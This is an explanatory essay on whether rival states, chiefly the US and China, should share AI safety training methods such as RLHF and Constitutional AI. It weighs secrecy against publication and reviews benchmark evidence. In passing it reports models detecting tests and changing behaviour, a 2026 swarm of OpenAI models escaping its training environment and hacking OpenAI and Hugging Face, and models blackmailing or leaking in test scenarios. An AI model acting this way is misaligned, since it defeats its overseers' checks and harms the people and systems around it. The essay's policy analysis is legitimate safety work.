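# Sharing AI Safety Training Methods Between Rival States

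## Safety training methods and the rivalry between states

Safety training methods are the procedures developers use to make AI systems follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and stay under human control. Companies in the United States and China build the most advanced of these systems, and both governments treat AI as a contest for power. A method that a company publishes, or that one government gives the other, therefore helps a competitor. It may help the competitor avoid an accident that would harm everyone, but it may also help them build better products or weapons.

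The American and Chinese governments have barely begun to talk about AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open an official dialogue, two years after the last one, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). When the talks started in September, the American side proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Such notifications would fall well short of sharing methods for preventing incidents.

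### What a safety training method consists of

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict what comes next. Being good at prediction gives the model no particular tendency to do what a user asks or to refuse what it should refuse. A safety training method tries to add these tendencies. It needs example answers or a written statement of principles to show the desired behaviour, a grader that scores the model's answers, a training procedure that shifts the model towards high scores, and tests that check the result.

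The best-known method uses human judgement for both the examples and the grading. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, GPT-3 answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model graded each answer, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

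Contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in the training. They preferred the trained model to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only what is in a given text, the trained model made things up in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent before the training. But it did worse on some standard language benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call this decline an "alignment tax", and they largely removed it by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training. It is a mild case of a safety-performance tradeoff, the choice between a more capable but riskier version of a technology and a safer but less capable one. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, still describes the same sequence of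 steps, and mentions newer variants that don't use a separate reward model.

Anthropic replaced much of the human grading with a short list of written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it would readily explain how to break into a neighbour's wifi. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then told it to criticise each answer against a principle and rewrite it accordingly. They repeated this several times, each time picking a principle at random from about ten, and trained a model on the rewritten answers. The next stage was grading, as at OpenAI, except that an AI model chose the better of two answers by consulting a principle. Those choices, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, trained the grader. Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to ones trained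 on human labels of harm. It was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and it explained its refusals where an earlier assistant had dodged the question.

Both methods are dual-use, meaning that they serve another end besides safety. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research. Another developer can use the same procedure with different principles, including ones that shield a government from criticism. Training from human feedback also raises capability, meaning what a system can do, whether or not it is safe. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of a GPT-3 without this training that was more than a hundred times its size. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues,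 2025) gives training from human feedback as its example of safety work that improves performance as a side effect.

Tests are the weak part of any safety training method. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that reinforcement learning rewards what a system does but reveals little about why, since many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Leading models can now often detect tests, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. So a state that receives a method with excellent test scores may still not know how safe the trained system will be in use.

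### What the method does not include

A safety training method is a procedure for training a model, so anyone who copies it still needs a model to apply it to, along with chips, data and skilled staff. Copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, provides a working system. LawAI, an institute for law and AI, stresses in a commentary that weights can be copied without limit and at no cost.

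A safety training method also differs from a test for dangerous abilities. The tests inside a training method check whether the training worked, while a dangerous-ability test measures what the model could do at its worst. Examples of such abilities in Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) include discovering new pathogens and deliberately evading a human operator. Sheehan warns that in some areas, working out how to test for an ability is close to working out how to build it. Bucknall and colleagues add that tests concerning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Dangerous-ability tests may well be harder to share than training methods.

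Tools for inspecting a model's inner workings are also distinct from training methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, lists how carefully developers train a model and how well they can look inside it as separate factors in controlling it. The research agenda *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also separates assessing risk from building trustworthy systems. These distinctions matter because "sharing AI safety" can mean sharing any of these things, and an argument about one often fails for another. For instance, Bucknall and colleagues rate how suitable four areas are for cooperation between rivals (verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation), but training methods are not one of them.

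### Degrees of sharing

The simplest way to share a method is to publish a paper. The paper explains the procedure, but the tens of thousands of human judgements behind it often stay private, as Bai and colleagues remark. Releasing code and data shares more. Anthropic, for example, put the principles and prompts of its 2022 method online, with sample answers from the model. A developer who publishes in either way cannot choose who receives the material.

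A confidential transfer between governments keeps that choice. The standard precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States shared basic designs for it with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and Bucknall and colleagues think this was possible because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests by analogy that the United States may again want its competitors to be safer for its own sake, provided that it does not help China advance its AI. It is doubtful that a training method can be separated from the system it protects as cleanly as a lock can, given how human feedback improved GPT-3.

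Joint research is the closest form of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic published joint safety research in 2025 to find blind spots in each other's internal testing, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*, but both companies are American. Joint work between the US and China happens mostly in universities. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Current proposals for the two governments involve looser cooperation. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country acts for its own reasons and the two exchange limited information about threats and good practice. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would include alignment (making systems do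 what people intend) in that exchange.

### How a developer's decision becomes a matter between states

Companies usually publish for their own reasons. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which published safety techniques spread to other companies and responsible practice attracts staff. Chinese companies can read these papers too. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China and say that the United States must protect its lead. Both companies also call for cooperation with China on safety. A government that wants both to protect its lead and to cooperate on safety has to ask which aim a given publication serves.

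Governments also have the legal means to intervene. American academics who work with foreign colleagues may have to check them against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, which names the items subject to export rules. In October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies, from advanced large models to agents, to its own export control catalogue, according to Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026). The draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on the nation's key sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defence, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. It covers the overseas deployment of restricted models but not access through programming interfaces, and it exempts technology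 that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A state with such a rule could therefore not use it to restrict a technology after publication.

Keeping safety methods secret would also invite diplomatic complaints like the one Pakistan made at the UN Security Council in September 2026, when it warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this warning as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones.

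### Why states race, and why one state's accident harms all

States race because they expect the winner to gain something lasting. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, rejects the hawkish case that the loser will be dominated at best and destroyed in a one-sided war at worst. It argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because a truce preserves the existing balance of power. Much depends on enmity, meaning how bad each state thinks it would be for the other to win. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was lagging behind a rival.

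This reasoning is easier to sympathise with when it comes from an individual. In a post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still develop and end his career, so he had no choice but to join the arms race.

It is less clear whether China as a state is racing. Rendall and colleagues think that it does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) first, and that talk of a race comes mostly from Americans. They note that the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race are absent. China's October draft is a modest step towards such controls. But a state may fear that its rival is racing even when it isn't, and Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could start one.

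Safety precautions take time, so the leader (the state ahead in capability) may skip them to stay ahead, and the laggard may skip them to catch up. The resulting damage can cross borders. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists this incident with others from the same summer, involving Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi-K3. The harm was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a forecast, and Amodei makes it while arguing for a slower pace. The economic risk is less speculative.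 A cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have worldwide effects like those of COVID, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Neither state can protect itself from such an event by taking precautions only at home.

### Three catastrophes

The most discussed catastrophe is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse. Safety training directly aims to prevent this. If a laggard would otherwise have trained its systems badly, a good method from the leader should make the disaster less likely. The gain shrinks if the laggard takes more risks because AI development has become safer, a response economists call risk compensation.

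War is a separate danger, and it could break out even if every AI system follows its instructions. States have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes such fears hard to settle because states cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles. They doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over seemingly harmless research, but note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Sabotage of a rival's AI project could also lead to war, and one proposed form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on such sabotage. Sharing safety training methods might calm a state that fears its rival's carelessness, but it might equally alarm a state that had counted on the rival's systems being too unreliable to use.

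Another risk is dominance, in which one state uses AI that it does control to gain lasting power over its rivals. A government could also misuse obedient AI against foreigners or its own citizens. Rendall and colleagues observe that even an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Safety training may do harm here, because a system that reliably follows orders is more useful to an army or a secret police.

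A rough way to keep the accounts is to multiply the probability of each catastrophe by how bad it would be, and add:

total risk = (P_control × H_control) + (P_war × H_war) + (P_dominance × H_dominance)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing a method cuts the chance of losing control from 10 to 9 percent, raises the chance of dominance from 5 to 7 percent, and leaves the chance of war unchanged. Anyone who thinks loss of control is more than twice as bad as dominance should share the method. An official who thinks living under the rival would be as bad as extinction should not, even if the two agree on every fact about the technology. Sheehan suggests that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. That is plausible if the 25 percent improvement reduces the risk of losing control and little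 else changes. But a more obedient model can raise the risk of dominance even if it is no more capable, and a ratio of safety to capability leaves out the risk of war. The decision to share each method with each recipient should therefore depend on the combined effect on all three risks.

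## The case for publishing safety methods and keeping capabilities secret

One option is to publish every safety training method and keep secret whatever makes models more powerful. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, defends this approach. The essay focuses mainly on governments because it assumes that states will take over the most advanced AI projects. Its evidence includes 2024 deals in which Anthropic and Meta gave American defence and intelligence agencies access to their models.

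### The argument from shared harm

Suppose the United States invents a better way to detect deceptive answers, or a training procedure that keeps a model's goals from drifting. The essay argues that classifying the method would give the United States a temporary edge in safety but leave its adversaries using worse methods. Publishing it would make the adversaries' systems safer too, and the United States would keep its lead in capability because alignment methods "don't help you train bigger models". An accident in either country can harm both, so safer systems abroad would also protect the United States. In the essay's view, the United States would lose a little lead time in return for a much larger reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

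People in both countries accept that the harm would be shared. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) compares the danger to a disease outbreak, which threatens the country where it starts and then everyone else, whereas a missile threatens the country it is aimed at. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes researchers based in China, uses an economics term for things that benefit everyone, whoever pays for them. Gardels uses the same term in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* when describing a meeting in Venice of Chinese and Western AI scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio.

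A small calculation with invented numbers shows what publication might gain. Suppose that two states each have a 20 percent chance of losing control of an AI system, that the accidents are independent, and that a new method halves the chance for any state that uses it. The chance of at least one accident is then:

- nobody has the method: 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36 percent
- only the leader has it: 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28 percent
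- both have it: 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19 percent

Classifying the method would still make the leader's own system safer, and in this example secrecy achieves nearly half of the possible gain. The essay is therefore too pessimistic when it claims that classification would leave the risk of someone losing control unchanged. Publication matters more when the laggard is less careful than the leader. If the leader starts with a 10 percent risk and the laggard with 40 percent, keeping the method secret lowers the total risk only from 46 to 43 percent, while publishing it lowers the total to 24 percent.

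### What developers would have to publish

The essay would place these duties on all developers, including military ones:

- put training code and procedures in public repositories
- publish tests that anyone can run
- publish the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave
- make the safety work reproducible by a third party before deployment
- disclose failures of alignment

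An independent authority, similar to the American standards agency NIST, would decide what counts as an improvement in alignment. International inspectors would check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

One difficulty, according to the essay, is that methods that improve safety often improve capability too, as training from human feedback does. It places methods on a spectrum, with tests, monitoring systems, red-team results and tools for looking inside models at the safe end because they add little capability. For mixed methods, developers could try to redact the details that matter for capability, even if outsiders could then no longer fully reproduce the work. Where redaction is impossible, the essay's position is to accept "a small capability cost", because developing safety methods separately and in secret would be worse.

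This admission makes the argument weaker for safety training methods than for other safety work. Everything at the safe end of the spectrum is a way of inspecting, testing or monitoring a model. The only training method the essay places on the spectrum is human feedback, which serves both safety and capabilities. It is also hard to see which part of that method could be kept secret to protect capabilities, since the same rankings made GPT-3 both more obedient and more useful.

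Sharing even the tests may do more harm than the essay suggests. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper about the British and American AI safety institutes, points out that many tests need special techniques to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and that others could use those techniques to do harm. Leaked results could also point a competitor to lines of research it had not thought promising.

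Outsiders cannot repeat a training procedure on a state's best model if the state keeps that model secret. They would have to use a weaker model, and success there might not carry over to the stronger one. Access is hard to arrange even between companies in the same country. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

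### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

The essay only briefly discusses why capabilities should stay secret. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom first issued as a technical report in 2016, gives one reason. If developers publish their algorithms and code, competitors end up closer together, because only computing power and data still separate them. In a close race, a leader that spends six months designing and testing a safeguard after the rest of the system is complete may lose the lead to a less careful team. A safeguard that makes the AI run a hundred times slower could have the same effect. Keeping capability research secret gives the leader room to adopt such safeguards.

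Bostrom writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided that developers can share the techniques without giving away much else. He is less sure about openness on what AI systems can do. It would help governments and researchers prepare, but in one simple model of an AI race it makes the race more dangerous, even if it reveals nothing about how to build the systems. Some of the essay's duties raise the same doubt, because tests that anyone can run will often reveal how capable a model is.

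Bostrom also warns that open development may lead laboratories to build on the same code and so copy the same flaw. The warning seems to apply to a safety method that everyone adopts. In the example above, both states have the method and each has a 10 percent chance of an accident. If accidents were independent, the chance of both states having one would be 1 percent. If a shared flaw caused every accident, that chance would rise to 10 percent. The chance of at least one accident would fall from 19 to 10 percent, but if one happened, neither state would have a sound system to help contain the other's.

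AI companies soon took up the distinction between kinds of openness. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, but expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AI projects to solve serious alignment problems before going further, though it does not commit to publishing anything in particular.

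### Errors, talent and public oversight

Publication may also improve safety methods. Bostrom thinks developers can fool themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its abilities, since they get more objective feedback on abilities. Outside critics would correct this optimism, so they should help safety research more than capability research.

AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. It predicts that in a secret project only a few dozen people would work on whether the latest systems are trustworthy, and that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. It proposes that companies give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal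 use, and that they publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system does not endanger the public. This goes much further than publishing methods, probably with good reason. The same training can produce different goals in different models, so critics need to study the trained model as well as the training method.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued more generally in 1989 that secrecy harms a country more than it helps in the long run, even in technology meant for use against an enemy, so open societies should tend to outperform secretive ones. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* summarises and criticises his argument. One exception is the US National Security Agency, which probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it.

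Openness also helps with recruitment. Researchers want to publish because it builds their reputation, and Bostrom suspects that the most talented young researchers want it most. The LessWrong essay quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who expects that a significant number of researchers would work elsewhere if the American government restricted publishing. This is a good argument against a general ban, but it applies equally to capabilities research, which the essay recommends controlling. A state that followed this advice would still disappoint many of the people it hoped to attract.

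One argument for openness is that secrecy can keep a state's own citizens from overseeing a project without hiding it from rivals. The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. AI Futures Project expects that the Chinese government would likewise find out about a secret American AGI, while the American public would not. The few people in charge might then misjudge whether the system is safe, or use it to take power. The author used to oppose openness because it would intensify the race, but now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. As a compromise, the author proposes telling the public what the latest systems can do and letting scientists study them, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. This is much more openness about capabilities than Bostrom was comfortable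 with.

If China will steal American safety methods anyway, publishing them reveals little to China, but it also does little to make Chinese systems safer. The remaining benefits are mostly domestic. Voters learn what their government is doing, and other American companies, which are probably less able than the Chinese state to steal the methods, get better ones than they have now.

### What follows if a premise is false

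The essay's claim that safety methods do not help anyone train a bigger model is plausible, since a grading procedure supplies neither chips nor data. But its conclusion that publication "costs nothing strategically" depends on its broader claim that these methods do not help a state win wars or build better products, which is much harder to believe. Rinehart (2026) observes in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. It would be odd for competition to create those incentives if the tools gave no competitive advantage.

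If the broader claim is false, publishing a safety method may still lower the chance of losing control, but a state has to weigh that gain against strengthening a rival. Bucknall and colleagues note that a leading state may refuse to cooperate on safety for this reason. Bostrom's argument about close races suggests that publication could also raise the risk of losing control, because a method that adds a lot of capability could shrink the leader's lead until the leader no longer has time to be careful.

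If safety methods add no capability and the harm from an accident mostly stays in the country where it happens, the leader has no selfish reason to publish its methods. Publishing would still make the rival safer, but a hostile government might be glad to see its rival's projects fail.

The benefit also depends on what the rival does with the method. A rival that ignores it or already has an equally good one gains nothing, though the leader loses nothing either. A rival that adopts it and then takes more risks could end up no safer than before.

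The essay also claims that publication will reduce the risk of AI-enabled authoritarianism. Dictators have always needed workers, loyal enforcers and many trustworthy informers, and the essay argues that AI could replace all three. But a dictator needs AI enforcers to obey, so a published safety method could strengthen a foreign dictatorship even if it adds no capability and prevents accidents everywhere. The claim is more reasonable for democracies, where citizens who can see how the state trains its AI have some chance of objecting.

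### A joint laboratory

Another way to keep one state from dominating the other is to share capabilities too. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) contrast AI with nuclear weapons. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI loses the cures and wealth the AI would have produced, which makes disarmament unattractive. But a model costs nothing to copy, so the leader could let the laggard catch up at once. The obstacle is trust, because either state could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one.

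Goldstein and Salib would therefore have the two governments jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. The laboratory, "OpenSeek", would combine a leading company from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investments into it. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because the best model is of little use to a state that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival. Neither side would have a reason to skimp on safety, because they would no longer be racing each other.

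The arrangement still seems to depend on trust. It reassures both states only while the joint laboratory stays ahead of all others, and each government would be tempted to keep some of its best researchers at home, in a secret project that also used everything the joint laboratory discovered. A common base model would not guarantee two equally safe systems, because developers do most safety training after the base model is finished, when the American and Chinese versions would diverge. An equal split of computing power might also be hard to enforce. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, calls binding commitments to share the benefits of AI "likely technically infeasible", and lists sharing safety and security research as one way to reduce racing through trust.

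The American and Chinese governments are far from creating a joint laboratory. When Elon Musk called for cooperation between the two countries' AI laboratories in September 2026, experts thought a sweeping deal at that month's summit was unlikely (Ruberry, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, 2026). The summit did produce a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, makes a suggestion closer to the LessWrong essay's. It proposes that the two governments agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

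### Why state agencies would comply

The essay argues that state agencies "won't voluntarily" publish their safety methods. It notes that agencies do not volunteer for audits either, and that democracies force openness on them through freedom of information laws, inspectors general and congressional oversight. It leaves open whether these institutions can act before national security exemptions become entrenched.

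This reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that a state loses nothing by publishing. If that were true, a national security agency should be willing to publish. The essay's explanation is that only those who want to deploy unsafe systems without scrutiny benefit from secrecy. Some agencies may want to hide their failures. Others may believe that a method would help the enemy, and for mixed methods they may be right. A legislature would have to tell these cases apart, using technical advice that comes partly from the agencies.

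Governments also cannot compel other states to publish. Congress can order the Pentagon to do so, but it is hard to see who could force the Chinese military to do the same. Experts quoted in *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, want the United States to be more open and to cooperate with China on preventing AI risks. The essay relies on international inspection to solve this enforcement problem, arguing that rivals prefer a world where nobody has unsafe systems to one where everybody does. But each state might prefer even more that only its rival be inspected, so inspection would work only if inspectors could catch cheating.

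Without such inspection, a mandate would probably lead the United States to publish its methods while China does not. On the essay's premises, the United States still benefits when China uses American methods, even if China shares nothing in return. An official who thinks the methods add capability would see each publication as helping a rival.

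## The case for keeping safety methods from rivals

The opposite policy is to treat safety training methods as secrets, like weapon designs, mainly out of fear that a rival could become dominant. "The Free World Must Prevail", part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world and control their own people completely. The obvious response to that fear is to guard chips and model weights. Guarding safety methods as well needs further argument, and the four arguments for it rest on quite different facts.

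### Four reasons to withhold a method

One reason to keep safety methods from rivals is that many of them also make a system more useful. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* claims that the major laboratories train their models on human feedback because competition requires it, not necessarily because they care about alignment. It lists ten results in which alignment-related techniques also improved performance. In one, a model trained for about an hour on 50,000 examples of criticising wrong solutions to mathematical problems did as well as models that had needed far more data. AE Studio does alignment research and wants the American government to fund more of it, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Several of its ten examples are also ordinary research on reasoning, which others might class as capability research. But if alignment does bring a competitive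 advantage, a government has a reason not to share the methods with its rivals.

A safety method can also matter strategically without making a system more capable. Voters, officials and generals would probably refuse to put an AI in charge of anything important, such as a power grid or a drone fleet, if there were a serious chance of losing control of it. Control of AI could then become the bottleneck in the race. This problem may get worse as systems improve, because current methods rely on people judging a model's behaviour, and people cannot judge plans that are too complicated for them to follow.

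Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated logistics system is worth 100 to an army when it works and costs the army 1,000 when it disobeys. If it disobeys with probability p, the expected value of using it is:

100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

At a 20 percent chance of disobedience, the value is −120, so the army does not use the system. A safety method that cuts the chance to 2 percent raises the value to 78, so the army uses it. The break-even point is about 9 percent. People usually make this argument to persuade those who want to win the race to spend more on alignment, not to defend secrecy. But a method that lets one army use its AI would also let the other army use its own.

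The argument about obedience is more moral than strategic. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that alignment methods fit a model to whatever values its owner chooses. The training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can also steer a model's politics. Soon after Elon Musk publicly objected to some answers from his company's model, Grok, its tone shifted towards his politics, apparently because of changes to the hidden instructions that precede each conversation.

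OpenAI's early work on human feedback supports the premise that these methods help whoever gives the orders. When Ouyang and colleagues told their trained model to be toxic, its output was much more toxic than that of the original GPT-3. They write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that the models mostly follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

Ball and Hackemann recommend competition between models, public education and more disclosure of how companies align their systems, at least to independent auditors. Secrecy would make that disclosure harder. They do not conclude that researchers should hide their methods or stop working on them, citing reported suicides linked to badly aligned models and the help that criminals could get from unguarded ones. A government that wants to withhold methods can use their premise, but it needs its own argument for secrecy.

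The last argument is about time. Aschenbrenner argues in his essay that "every month of lead will matter for safety", because in a tight race each side would abandon caution for fear that the other would get superintelligence first. He means a lead in AI generally. A lead in safety methods would let the leader make its own system safe sooner, whether or not it kept those methods secret. Secrecy would give it a further advantage only if the laggard had to wait without them.

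Suppose the leader finishes a powerful system six months before its rival does, and that making such a system trustworthy takes three months with the best safety method and nine without it. If the rival insists on a trustworthy system, it will deploy one nine months after the leader's system was built if the leader shares the method, and 15 months after if the leader keeps it secret, so secrecy gains the leader six months. If the rival skips the safety work, it will deploy after six months either way, and secrecy gains the leader no time. Secrecy therefore delays only a careful rival, which is a problem for the argument because it is the reckless rival that makes the leader want more time.

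### What human feedback did for GPT-3

The best-known evidence that a safety method can make a system more useful comes from a 2022 study by Ouyang and colleagues, who trained models of three sizes on human feedback and called them InstructGPT. OpenAI's contractors preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions.

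For the largest model, the training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day), while the original training of GPT-3 took 3,640. A developer that already had GPT-3 could therefore get the improvement with less than 2 percent of the computation used to train the original model. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

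To test whether any further training on varied tasks would have had this effect, the researchers trained versions of GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks. They compared these versions and InstructGPT with a model that had only imitated the contractors' example answers. InstructGPT won about 73 percent of its comparisons, while the versions trained on public tasks won 27 and 30 percent. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so it had not simply learned the tastes of a few people.

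These results measure whether people liked the answers. They do not show that the small model had more knowledge than the large one, and the trained model still did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including translation, even after the researchers had reduced the alignment tax. Human feedback seems mostly to have made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. That would still concern a government worried about a rival, because a rival with a powerful model that is hard to control would welcome a way to make it usable for 2 percent of the cost.

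### How far safety benchmarks track capability

A broader question is whether models that score well on safety are simply the more capable ones. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using the single statistical factor that best separated the models, which accounted for 71 percent of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100 percent means the reverse order. They counted anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at about 68 percent on average.

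| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Good conversation, as graded by an AI model | 79% |
| Winning users' votes against other chatbots | 62% |
| Treating groups equally in hypothetical decisions | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by an AI model | −43% |
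| Not echoing the user's opinions | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked models' capability. They warn that a company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise it as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

This evidence on secrecy is suggestive but indirect, because the study compared models and did not test training methods. A high correlation means that more capable models tend to score better, but not that training a model to know moral norms would make it better at chemistry. The results for user preference are the most relevant, since human feedback trains a model to produce the answers that people prefer, and people prefer capable models. That fits what happened with GPT-3. The results for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety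 training, point the other way. Scaling up models did not make them resistant to jailbreaks, so developers probably need dedicated methods, which might add little general capability.

The models in that study are now old, and newer work complicates its findings. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, this time including their behaviour as agents that carry out tasks with tools. They measured capability with two tests of academic knowledge. On the same scale as above, knowledge correlated at 60 percent with success at practical tasks, at 8 percent with resisting jailbreaks, and at −44 percent with refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the group to about 40 models, the figure for blackmail and leaks shrank to −16 percent and the figure for jailbreaks rose to 34 percent. Models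 with similar knowledge but different developers also differed in safety. That would make sense if developers' training choices matter a good deal, though Wang and colleagues caution that none of these findings are causal.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to test the same capability ranked models consistently, but those meant to test the same safety concept did not. So there is no single answer to how much capability comes with "safety", and an official who wants to know whether a method would strengthen a rival has to look at that method.

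### Refusal training can cost capability

Direct experiments on refusal training are more informative, because researchers measure the same model before and after. Much of the recent work concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a brief refusal. The training took ten minutes and cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4 percent to 0.8 percent. But the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4 percent to 32.5 percent, which was lower than the 40.8 percent scored by the ordinary model it was built from.

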